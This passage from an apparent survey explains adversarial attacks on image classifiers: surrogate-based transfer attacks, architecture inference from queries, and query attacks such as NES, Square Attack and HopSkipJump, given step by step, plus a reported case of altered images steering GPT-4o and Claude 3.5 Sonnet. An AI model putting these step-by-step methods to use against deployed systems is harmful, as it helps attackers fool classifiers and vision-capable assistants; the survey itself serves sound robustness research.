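How well an attack transfers depends on more than how similar the two models' designs are. Wang and colleagues tested ten attacks designed for ViT surrogates. All ten fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, more often than they fooled the transformers PiT and Visformer, and eight fooled it more often than they fooled Swin, another transformer. VGG-16 seems to be an easy target whatever the surrogate, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues' analysis that the target's own gradient limits the damage any surrogate can do.

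### Inferring the architecture from queries

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture may be able to work it out. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, trained what they call a metamodel, which classifies other classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Collect many networks whose architectures are known.
2. Send the same set of images to each one and record its answers.
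3. Train the metamodel to predict a network's architecture from those answers.
4. Send the images to the target and give its answers to the metamodel.

Oh and colleagues trained a "metamodel" to infer a network's design from its outputs, using about 11,000 networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks differed in 12 respects, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used for training. With the probabilities from 100 queries, the metamodel was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. With only the top label for each image, it was right 39.5% of the time, little better than guessing, because accurate networks mostly give the same labels. To learn more from labels alone, the researchers designed a single image that most networks label "1" if they contain a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each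 small region, and "0" if they don't. The label for that image correctly indicated whether a network had such a layer 94.8% of the time.

They then turned to 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five convolutional families. After 100 queries, the metamodel identified the target's family 90.4% of the time, and after 1,000 queries 94.8%. To see what this was worth, they attacked each target with surrogates chosen on the basis of different knowledge:

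| What the attacker knows | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the family (one surrogate from each) | 82.2% |
| The family predicted from queries | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The weights | 100.0% |

Knowing the model's family added 4 points, and 100 queries were enough to gain most of that. Having the weights added another 14 points. These rates include ordinary errors, and the networks misclassified about 31% of the images before any attack. The test also used only 100 images, so a difference of 4 points could be partly luck.

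The average also hides large differences between families. Here are the error rates for each target family when the attacker uses other members of the same family, compared with a mixture of all five:

| Target family | Same family | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 64% | 70% |
| VGG | 96% | 93% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 95% | 93% |
| ResNet | 87% | 75% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 80% |

Knowing the target's family helped a lot against ResNet and DenseNet, very little against the two VGG families, and not at all against SqueezeNet, a network designed to use few parameters. All five families are convolutional, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by learning that the target is a transformer. The metamodel also needs examples of every family it might have to recognise.

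### Ensembles of surrogates

The mixture in Oh and colleagues' experiment is an ensemble, meaning a group of surrogates that the attacker tries to fool with the same image. With $T$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_T$ and a wanted label $t$, the attacker looks for the allowed image $x'$ that minimises the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L(f_i(x'), t)$$

A change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate does little to lower this average, so the attacker tends to find weaknesses that the surrogates share. If the surrogates are varied enough, the target probably has some of them too, whatever its architecture.

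Researchers used to combine only a few surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 ImageNet classifiers to attack seven others, among them Swin models. The attacks aimed at a chosen label with a budget of 8/255. The success rate rose roughly in line with

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the wanted label. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of points. If one surrogate gives 10% and a doubling adds 8 points, for example, then 64 surrogates give 58%. The 32 surrogates added last therefore help no more than the second one did. The formula also has to fail eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%, and with small ensembles the results varied widely depending on which surrogates the researchers happened to pick.

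Simply averaging the surrogates' gradients works poorly in large ensembles. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients cancelled out more as they added models. They got the steady increase only with methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree.

They also attacked commercial chatbots that accept images, whose architectures the companies had not published. As surrogates they used 12 public CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. At a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 99% of its descriptions when the pictures were altered to make it do so, and a car in 52% when a car was the target. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 91% and 42%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the result showed that an attacker could fool the leading systems of 2024 without knowing their architectures.

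Large ensembles need a lot of memory and time. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces both by using only some of the surrogates at each step and changing the selection as the attack proceeds. Using two of four surrogates per step, instead of all four, cut the attack's time from 5.4 minutes to 3.1 and lowered its average success rate from 45.2% to 44.4%. The full ensemble fooled two convolutional targets about 78% of the time but two transformers only 30% and 34% of the time, so four surrogates are not always enough to make up for an unknown architecture.

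An attacker can also choose the surrogates more carefully. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, proved a bound on the attacker's average loss over possible targets, where a lower loss means a stronger attack. In simplified form it is

$$R_{\text{targets}} \leq R_{\text{surrogates}} + r + \eta D + \text{constant}$$

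Here $R_{\text{surrogates}}$ is the average loss on the surrogates, and $r$ measures how much the attack weakens if the image changes slightly. The attacker can calculate and reduce both. $D$ measures how much the surrogates' weaknesses differ from those of the possible targets, and $\eta$ is its weight. An attacker who doesn't know the target cannot calculate $D$, but can try to keep it small by choosing surrogates with many kinds of weakness. Zheng and colleagues therefore combine convolutional networks with transformer-like ones, and include versions of each trained with and without adversarial examples.

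*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with programs that detect objects in images, favors surrogates whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity to one another. A surrogate works best when its gradient points the same way as the target's, but an attacker who doesn't know the target's direction has a better chance of coming close to it with surrogates whose gradients point in different directions.

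### Whether the best surrogate matches the target

A surrogate from the target's architecture family is often the best choice. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks between two similar VGG networks succeeded more than 90% of the time, nearly twice as often as attacks from other architectures. However, an attack from one network to another could work much better than the reverse, especially when their architectures differed. Similarity cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

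Some surrogates seem to produce stronger attacks for reasons other than their similarity to the target. Mądry and colleagues attacked a small network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Attacks built on an independently trained copy lowered its accuracy to 6.6%, but attacks built on a surrogate with layers ten times wider lowered it to 1.4%, almost as far as an attack using the target's own weights (1.2%). When they adversarially trained both the small and wide networks, the matching copy was the stronger surrogate, leaving the small network with 57.7% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the wide surrogate.

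Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer better between similar networks. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks respond internally to the same images, and ran 14 attacks between them. They found no consistent relationship between similarity and success. AlexNet, a simple network from 2012, was the best surrogate for 8 of the 14 attacks. The large RegNet_X_32GF was the worst surrogate for 8 attacks and the easiest target for all 14.

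This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' view that a surrogate works better when its loss depends less on chance variation in training, but the evidence is weak. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Some of the success rates are also strange. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time after transfer, compared with an average of 87% on the networks they were made for, and PGD transferred more often when it had to produce a particular label than when any error counted as success.

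An attacker can't pick the best surrogate by how well it resists attack either, at least among the defended CIFAR-10 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

Developers who test their own models don't know which surrogate an attacker will use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) advises them to use more than two surrogates, including at least one with high CKA similarity to their model and at least one with low similarity. Klause and Bunzel's results give little reason to think that CKA will identify the most dangerous surrogate, but following this advice at least keeps developers from testing only with surrogates that resemble their own model.

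## Experiments that vary the training loss and method

Developers who train the same architecture on the same images still choose a loss function, a penalty on large weights, a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), when to stop, and whether to include adversarial examples. An attacker who learns these choices can copy them when training a surrogate, but copying them exactly often doesn't produce the best surrogate. Adversarial training is the main exception, because an adversarially trained target is much easier to attack through a surrogate that was also adversarially trained.

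### What the training loss adds

An attacker who has the weights doesn't need the training loss, which affects a model's answers only through them. The attack that Demontis and colleagues used, for example, maximises

$$\ell(y, x', w) = -y f(x')$$

where the correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the sign of the score $f(x')$ gives the predicted label. They used this one attack loss against support vector machines, logistic classifiers, ridge classifiers and neural networks, although these models do not share a training loss.

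An attacker who reuses the training loss may get no direction from it, or the wrong one. Support vector machines usually minimise the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yf(x))$. This loss is zero wherever the model is right by a margin of more than 1, so its gradient there is zero too. Ridge classifiers minimise the squared error, $(1 - yf(x))^2$. If the label $y$ is $+1$ and the score $f(x)$ is 2, this loss increases as the score rises to 3, so an attacker who increases the loss makes the model more confident in the right answer.

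The loss matters more in a transfer attack, because it helps determine the surrogate's weights and therefore its gradient. Very few experiments change only the training loss. Demontis and colleagues came close when they trained three kinds of linear classifier on the same data, each with its own loss. But the classifiers also had different penalties on large weights, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity across learning algorithms, so their results do not isolate the effect of the loss. There is much more evidence about the rest of the training method.

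### Simpler surrogates

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A common form, weight decay, penalises large weights. Demontis and colleagues tested how regularisation affects surrogates, using images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, and repeated the experiment with ten splits of the data. For each learning algorithm, they trained a complex model and a simpler, more strongly regularised one. The simpler neural network, for example, had a weight decay of 0.01, while the complex one had none.

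For all five surrogate algorithms, the simpler model produced attacks that transferred better. Judging by the reported significance levels, it did so in all ten repetitions. The simpler surrogates also did about as well with a fifth of the data. In a second test, on Android malware, the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any. Attacks from the simpler surrogates again transferred better, in at least nine of the ten repetitions.

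Demontis and colleagues attribute this to stability. They trained each surrogate on ten different samples of the data and measured how much its loss at a given input varied:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\big]^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over training samples. Simpler models had a lower $V$ and gradients that were, on average, closer in direction to the targets' gradients.

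An evasion attacker therefore has little need to know how strongly the developer regularised the target. Demontis and colleagues recommend a strongly regularised surrogate whatever the target's regularisation. For poisoning attacks, however, the best surrogates usually had about the same regularisation as the target, so Demontis and colleagues advise a poisoning attacker to find out the target's level of regularisation.

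Their experiments also help explain why Katzir and Elovici found random forests so easy to fool with altered digits. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel slightly is likely to cross a threshold like this in most trees. The forests were much harder to fool on malware, where the attacker could change only a few features.

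Training choices also make the target itself easier or harder to fool. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that lowering a target's learning rate improved its robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. An attacker who knew the learning rate and could use either method might therefore choose better between them.

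### Early stopping and flat minima

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained ten target classifiers with different architectures on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on the same data with the same settings. At a budget of 4/255, attacks on the fully trained surrogate fooled the targets 56.1% of the time, compared with 70.2% for attacks on the surrogate as it stood at epoch 54. They chose that epoch by testing on other models of their own, which a real attacker could also do without querying the target.

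Other ways of training the surrogate worked better still:

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, complete | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| SAM with a large neighbourhood | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| AGSAM, a variant of SAM | 85.7% | 53.1% |

SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for a flat minimum, meaning weights that keep the training loss low even if they change a little. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Without weight decay, the update is

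$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \nabla L\!\left(w_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(w_t)\rVert}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Gubri and colleagues used a $\rho$ six to eight times the usual size. This made an ImageNet classifier slightly less accurate on ordinary images (67.9%, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training), so the better surrogate was the worse classifier.

Earlier researchers had suggested that early stopping works because networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. Gubri and colleagues tested this by training surrogates on datasets that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mainly one kind of feature or the other. Both kinds of surrogate were best at about the same point in training and then got worse. If the suggestion were right, the surrogate trained on fragile features should have kept improving.

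Attacks transferred best just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, when the sharpness of the minimum also fell. Moving the cut to another epoch usually moved this peak in transfer too, and there was no peak with a constant learning rate. The success of SAM supports the idea that flatter minima make attacks transfer better, although SAM may also change other properties of a network.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also linked early stopping to a smoother loss. When the surrogate was undertrained, a basic gradient attack transferred nearly as well as one with momentum.

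Slight adversarial training uses very small changes to the training images. For the ImageNet surrogate, the total length of the change was at most 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that length alters each value by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. In its regressions, these two properties accounted for attack success almost as well as a set of four. The trade-off would explain why a little adversarial training can make a better surrogate than a lot.

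Copying the target's weight decay did help. Gubri and colleagues found that attacks transferred best when their surrogate used the same weight decay as the targets, and less well when it used a stronger one. This seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, but their networks had either no weight decay or a fairly strong one, while Gubri and colleagues started from a standard value of 0.0005. Attacks may transfer less well when weight decay is either too weak or too strong.

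### Why a faithful copy can be a poor surrogate

Even a faithful copy has peculiarities that come from the random numbers used in training, and they differ from the target's.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the target's gradient has one part that all well-trained models share and another that is peculiar to the target. Let each have length 1 and be perpendicular to the other. A faithful copy has the same shared part and its own peculiar part, also of length 1, in an unrelated direction. The cosine between the two gradients, which for a linear target is the fraction of the best attack that the surrogate achieves, is then

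$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1}\,\sqrt{1+1}} = 0.5$$

If the attacker's training method halves the surrogate's peculiar part, the cosine rises to $1/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{1.25}) \approx 0.63$. Removing that part entirely would raise it to 0.71. Either change makes the surrogate less like a typical product of the developer's training but brings its direction closer to the target's. Regularisation, early stopping and SAM may all work this way.

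This reasoning assumes that the surrogate and the target share a large part of their gradients. Adversarial training can change which features a network relies on, so even a very smooth surrogate trained on ordinary images may have little in common with an adversarially trained target.

### Defended and undefended surrogates

Adversarial training changes the training loss itself. Instead of the loss on each training image, the developer minimises the highest loss that an attacker could cause within a budget $\epsilon$:

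$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum compare defended and undefended surrogates on a large scale. They ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of published defences, most of which are forms of adversarial training. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To choose defended surrogates, they ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and took the worst, median and best.

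VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack that uses momentum and averages gradients from nearby images, gave these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% |
| Undefended surrogate | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Median defended surrogate | 29.82% | 29.47% |

Against defended targets, the attack added 3.40 percentage points of error with an undefended surrogate and 17.19 with a defended one, about five times as much. Choosing the wrong surrogate made a larger difference against undefended targets, where the error rate fell from 85.55% with an undefended surrogate to 29.82% with a defended one. On ImageNet, the same attack added 1.67 points against defended targets with an undefended surrogate and 8.07 with a defended one.

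Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best of the nine attacks added 4.61 points with an undefended surrogate, and the best attack with the median defended surrogate added 17.19.

The LGV attack was an exception to the rule that surrogate and target should match. With the median defended surrogate, it still caused a 91.89% error rate on undefended CIFAR-10 targets. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum think this may undo the defence.

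Their evidence that a more robust defended surrogate is no better comes from ten models, one from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from about −0.5 to 0.5. But with only ten models, even a moderate relationship would be hard to detect.

### What disclosing a defence is worth

These results suggest that a developer might gain by keeping a defence secret. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum studied this as a game. The developer deploys a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the deployed model's error rate, which the developer wants to keep low. In one version both choose without knowing the other's choice, and in a second the developer announces its choice first.

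The last two rows of the table above give the payoffs for VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10. Defending the model lowers its error rate whichever surrogate the attacker picks, from 85.55% to 15.68% if the surrogate is undefended and from 29.82% to 29.47% if it is defended. The attacker can work out that the developer will defend the model, and will choose a defended surrogate. The error rate is then 29.47% with or without an announcement, so the attacker gains nothing from disclosure, even though an undefended surrogate would have lowered the error rate by 13.79 points.

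On ImageNet, the attacker cannot be so sure:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker always used a defended surrogate, the developer would do slightly better with an undefended model. But if the developer always used an undefended model, the attacker would switch surrogates. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, both choose at random. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker uses an undefended surrogate. It has to make the developer's two options equally good:

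$$58.16p + 34.84(1-p) = 30.01p + 36.41(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 0.053$. A similar calculation shows that the developer should use an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The average error rate is then 36.07%. If the developer must announce a definite choice, a defended model is best, and the attacker matches it and achieves an error rate of 36.41%. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

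The game contains two quantities that are easy to confuse. The value of matching is how much more error the right surrogate causes than the wrong one. The value of disclosure is how much the attacker gains from being told, compared with guessing as well as possible. When the developer's best announced choice is a defended model, as here, the two are related by

$$\text{value of disclosure} = p \times \text{value of matching}$$

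because being told helps only when the attacker would otherwise have picked an undefended surrogate. The table gives both values for two of the attacks, in percentage points:

| Attack and dataset | Value of matching | Chance of a wrong guess | Value of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 13.79 | 0% | 0 |
| AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 11.18 | 9.3% | 1.04 |
| VNI-FGSM, ImageNet | 6.40 | 5.3% | 0.34 |
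| AutoAttack, ImageNet | 3.83 | 16.7% | 0.64 |

Among the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, the value of disclosure was highest for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at 1.04 points, and was zero for seven combinations. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the value of disclosure was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum conclude that transparency can harm security. In this game the harm is very small, and a developer could avoid it only by deploying an undefended model some of the time. But this result depends on the attacker guessing well whether the model is defended. An attacker who guessed by tossing a coin would lose about 7 points on average against a defended CIFAR-10 model, and disclosure would remove that loss.

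The game counts only errors on attacked images, so guessing the developer's choice may be harder in practice. Defended models make more mistakes on ordinary images, so a developer who expects few attacks may prefer an undefended one. Based on the CIFAR-10 figures for VNI-FGSM, if the attacker always matches the developer's choice, an undefended model makes fewer errors overall when less than about 10% of inputs are adversarial. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer weighs the two kinds of error could gain more from disclosure than an attacker in the game does.

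### Where the studies disagree

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The attack, MIG, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. The budget was 16/255 on ImageNet images. The table gives the targets' average accuracy:

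| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary surrogate | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The results in the right-hand column agree with those of Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, and with Mądry and colleagues' finding that a copy trained on ordinary images was almost useless against their defended network. The results in the left-hand column differ from the ImageNet tests by Fenaux and colleagues, where undefended targets had an average error rate of 57.4% across the nine attacks when the surrogate was undefended, compared with 32.4% for the median defended surrogate.

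The budget probably accounts for part of the difference. A defended surrogate resists small changes, so an attacker with a small budget often can't find one that fools it. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on a defended ResNet-50 using the model's own weights. The attack succeeded on 32.2% of images at a budget of 4/255 and on 88.2% at 16/255.

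The strength of the adversarial training also differed. Awad and colleagues trained their defended models against changes of 2/255, then attacked with a budget eight times as large. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum attacked with the same budgets that RobustBench uses to test its models. Awad and colleagues' surrogates may therefore have been more like the slightly adversarially trained ones that Gubri and colleagues found effective against ordinary targets.

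Which surrogate works better also depends on the target. In Awad and colleagues' results, an ordinary surrogate sometimes worked better than an adversarially trained one when the target was an ordinary model from the same family. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 left a larger DenseNet with 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks from the adversarially trained version. For two EfficientNets, the figures were 14.4% and 22.9%. An ordinary surrogate seems to share more fragile features with a model from the same family than with an unrelated one.

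Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that a defended surrogate worked well against undefended targets at a budget of 16/255. PGD on a defended Swin transformer fooled four undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, while PGD on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the three with other architectures only 6.2% of the time. But the two surrogates also differed in architecture. The stronger OPS attack on an undefended ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, fooled the three other undefended classifiers 95.5% of the time. So a defended surrogate is not always the best choice against undefended targets, even with a large budget.

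None of these experiments varies the budget, the strength of adversarial training and the targets one at a time, so they can't show how much of the disagreement each factor explains.

### Weaknesses that defences share

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a budget of 16/255 can exaggerate transfer, because such large changes may degrade an image enough to confuse any model. Their main tests therefore used 4/255 and only images that every model classified correctly. In these tests, matching the target's defence was more useful than matching its architecture. Images made with PGD on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled a defended ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while those made on three defended networks with other architectures fooled it about 7% of the time.

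The rates are low partly because defended models are hard to fool at this budget even with full access. For example, PGD run on a defended Swin fooled a defended ViT on 13.6% of images, about a third of the 42.0% that PGD achieved with the ViT's own weights. The pattern was similar in systems that answer questions about images. Attacks built on an ordinary image encoder almost never worked on defended encoders, while attacks built on one defended encoder worked on another 6% to 12% of the time.

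Purifiers shared their weaknesses to a greater extent. A purifier is a filter that tries to remove adversarial changes before the classifier sees the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked eight of them, from simple blurring to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. As the surrogate they used a light diffusion purifier called DDIM. The table shows success rates at a budget of 4/255 for three of the targets:

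| What the attacker allowed for | Mean filter | JPEG compression | DiffPure (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 31.4% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Mean filter | 100.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| DDIM | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |

In every case the attacker had the exact weights of the classifier behind the purifier, so these figures isolate the value of knowing about the defence. They do not apply to an attacker who has to build a surrogate for the whole system. Against DiffPure, an attacker who ignored the purifier succeeded 6% of the time. Attacking through a different diffusion purifier raised this to 63.6%, without access to DiffPure. Using a simple filter as the surrogate hardly helped, so the attacker needed a surrogate defence at least roughly as strong as the real one.

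## Experiments that vary what the model's answers reveal

In most of the transfer experiments so far, the attacker got no answers from the target while preparing the attack. An attacker who can send trial inputs learns something from each answer, and how much they learn depends on whether the target returns scores for every label, for only the top few, or for none.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, compared these cases on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. In each case, the attacker could change any pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label.

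| What the target returns | Chosen label | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all 1,000 labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Queries can cost money. At the time, Clarifai charged \$2.40 per 1,000 predictions for one of its models after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about \$22 if the model returned all its scores, \$113 if it returned only the top score and \$6,500 if it returned only the label.

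An attacker who gets no answers from the model has to rely on transfer, which is much less reliable for a chosen label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the examples made on an ensemble of surrogates produced the chosen label. Newer transfer attacks do better. L2T, for example, reaches 41.5% on a ViT, though with a slightly larger budget.

Each row of the table also used a different algorithm, so the differences don't come only from the answers.

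### Estimating a gradient from scores

ZOO, the attack that estimates and updates one pixel value at a time, avoids calculating a full gradient. Ilyas and colleagues do estimate a full gradient, but only roughly, with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES):

1. Draw 25 random patterns $u_i$, each as large as the image.
2. Add a faint copy of each pattern to the image and query the target, then subtract it and query again.
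3. Weight each pattern by the difference between the two scores, and average the results.
4. Take a PGD step using the signs of this average, and start again.

If $P(t \mid x)$ is the target's score for the wanted label $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(t \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(t \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

with $n = 25$ and $\sigma = 0.001$. Each step costs 50 queries, so the median attack of 11,550 queries took about 231 steps. Measuring a single gradient one pixel value at a time would take 536,406 queries, about 46 times as many as this entire attack.

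A rough calculation shows how so few queries can be enough. In 231 steps the attacker tests 5,775 random directions, while the image has 268,203 dimensions. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the average of all the estimates would have a cosine with the true gradient of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}775}{5{,}775 + 268{,}203}} \approx 0.15$$

Against a linear target, an attacker with this cosine has to move the image about seven times as far as an attacker who knows the weights. The budget often allows that. In the panda example, a change of 0.007 was enough, about a seventh of the 0.05 allowed here, although that attack counted any wrong label as a success.

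Experiments also suggest that an attacker can often succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that an attacker who gets the signs right for only the largest 20% to 30% of the gradient's entries can succeed more than 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The attacker doesn't need to search in every direction either. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) restricted a score attack on CIFAR-10 to combinations of a small set of random directions, chosen in advance for each image. The images have 3,072 dimensions, but increasing the number of directions beyond 500 barely changed the results.

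### Random search

The Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It tries a change and keeps it if it helps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour up or down by the whole budget, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Within it, reset each colour to the full budget up or down, again at random.
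3. Query the target. Keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the target makes a mistake or the queries run out.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, so one query tests a change to thousands of values.

The table compares score attacks on Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.05, where any wrong label counts as a success. The figures for NES and for Bandits, which carries its gradient estimate over from step to step, come from Yan and colleagues. The others come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who allowed 10,000 queries per image. Their figures for Bandits (96.6% and 218 queries) nearly match those of Yan and colleagues, so the two sets of tests seem comparable.

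| Attack | Any error | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.7% | 800 |
| Bandits | 95.8% | 222 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 24 |

All four attackers get the same kind of answer from the model, yet the median number of queries falls by a factor of 33. On a VGG-16 network, the Square Attack's median was one query, so its opening stripes were usually enough to fool the network.

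Andriushchenko and colleagues changed their attack's design one part at a time to see which parts reduced the number of queries. Against a ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels independently and 73 when it changed squares of uniform colour. Replacing the attack's starting stripes with random noise raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

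"Square Attack" attributes the advantage of squares to the shape of a convolutional network's filters, which are also small squares. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. An attacker who knows only that the target is probably convolutional can therefore avoid most of the queries that would otherwise be needed. The attack also works on models whose gradients are misleading, and on some defended models it did better than gradient attacks that used the weights.

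If an attacker will accept any error, the model's answers may help less than these figures suggest. The transfer attack OPS fooled an Inception-v3 model 98.7% of the time without any queries, although its perturbation budget was about a quarter larger.

### Walking along the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only labels gets no sign of progress until the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues therefore made 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and counted how many the target model gave the wanted label. That count can stand in for a score, but it takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold difference in queries between the last two rows of their table.

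Other label attacks stay close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the image does change the label. The Boundary Attack takes random steps along it and drifts towards the original image. HopSkipJump chooses its steps more carefully:

1. Start with an image that the target already gets wrong in the desired way.
2. Query the midpoint between this image and the original, and keep halving the gap until the image lies almost on the boundary.
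3. Add random patterns $u_i$ to the image and query each noisy copy. Record $s_i = +1$ if the label is still wrong and $s_i = -1$ if it is correct again.
4. Average the products $s_i u_i$. The result points roughly straight into the region where the target is wrong.
5. Take a step in that direction, and return to step 2.

Each round usually ends closer to the original. The halving in step 2 takes only ten queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the gap.

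The same trick can turn labels into a precise number. For any direction $v$, let

$$g(v) = \min\{r > 0 : F(x + rv) \neq y\}$$

where $F$ is the target's label and $y$ is the correct one. This is the distance from the original image to the first mistake in that direction. Chen (2020), in *RayS*, searches for the direction with the smallest distance, considering only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. The attack flips the signs for half the image, measures $g$ by repeated halving, and keeps the flip if the distance falls. It then tries quarters, eighths and so on.

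Liu and colleagues proved that, with enough queries, attacks like RayS approach the direction of the one-step gradient attack. To find a better starting pattern, their own attack measures how strongly the original image varies at each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine texture, and makes noise with the same profile. On a ResNet-50, this noise reached the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for ordinary random noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting pattern. The attack needs no queries to make this noise.

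The number of queries an attack needs is still falling. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum to this kind of search in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, and their attack needed fewer queries than 13 earlier ones.

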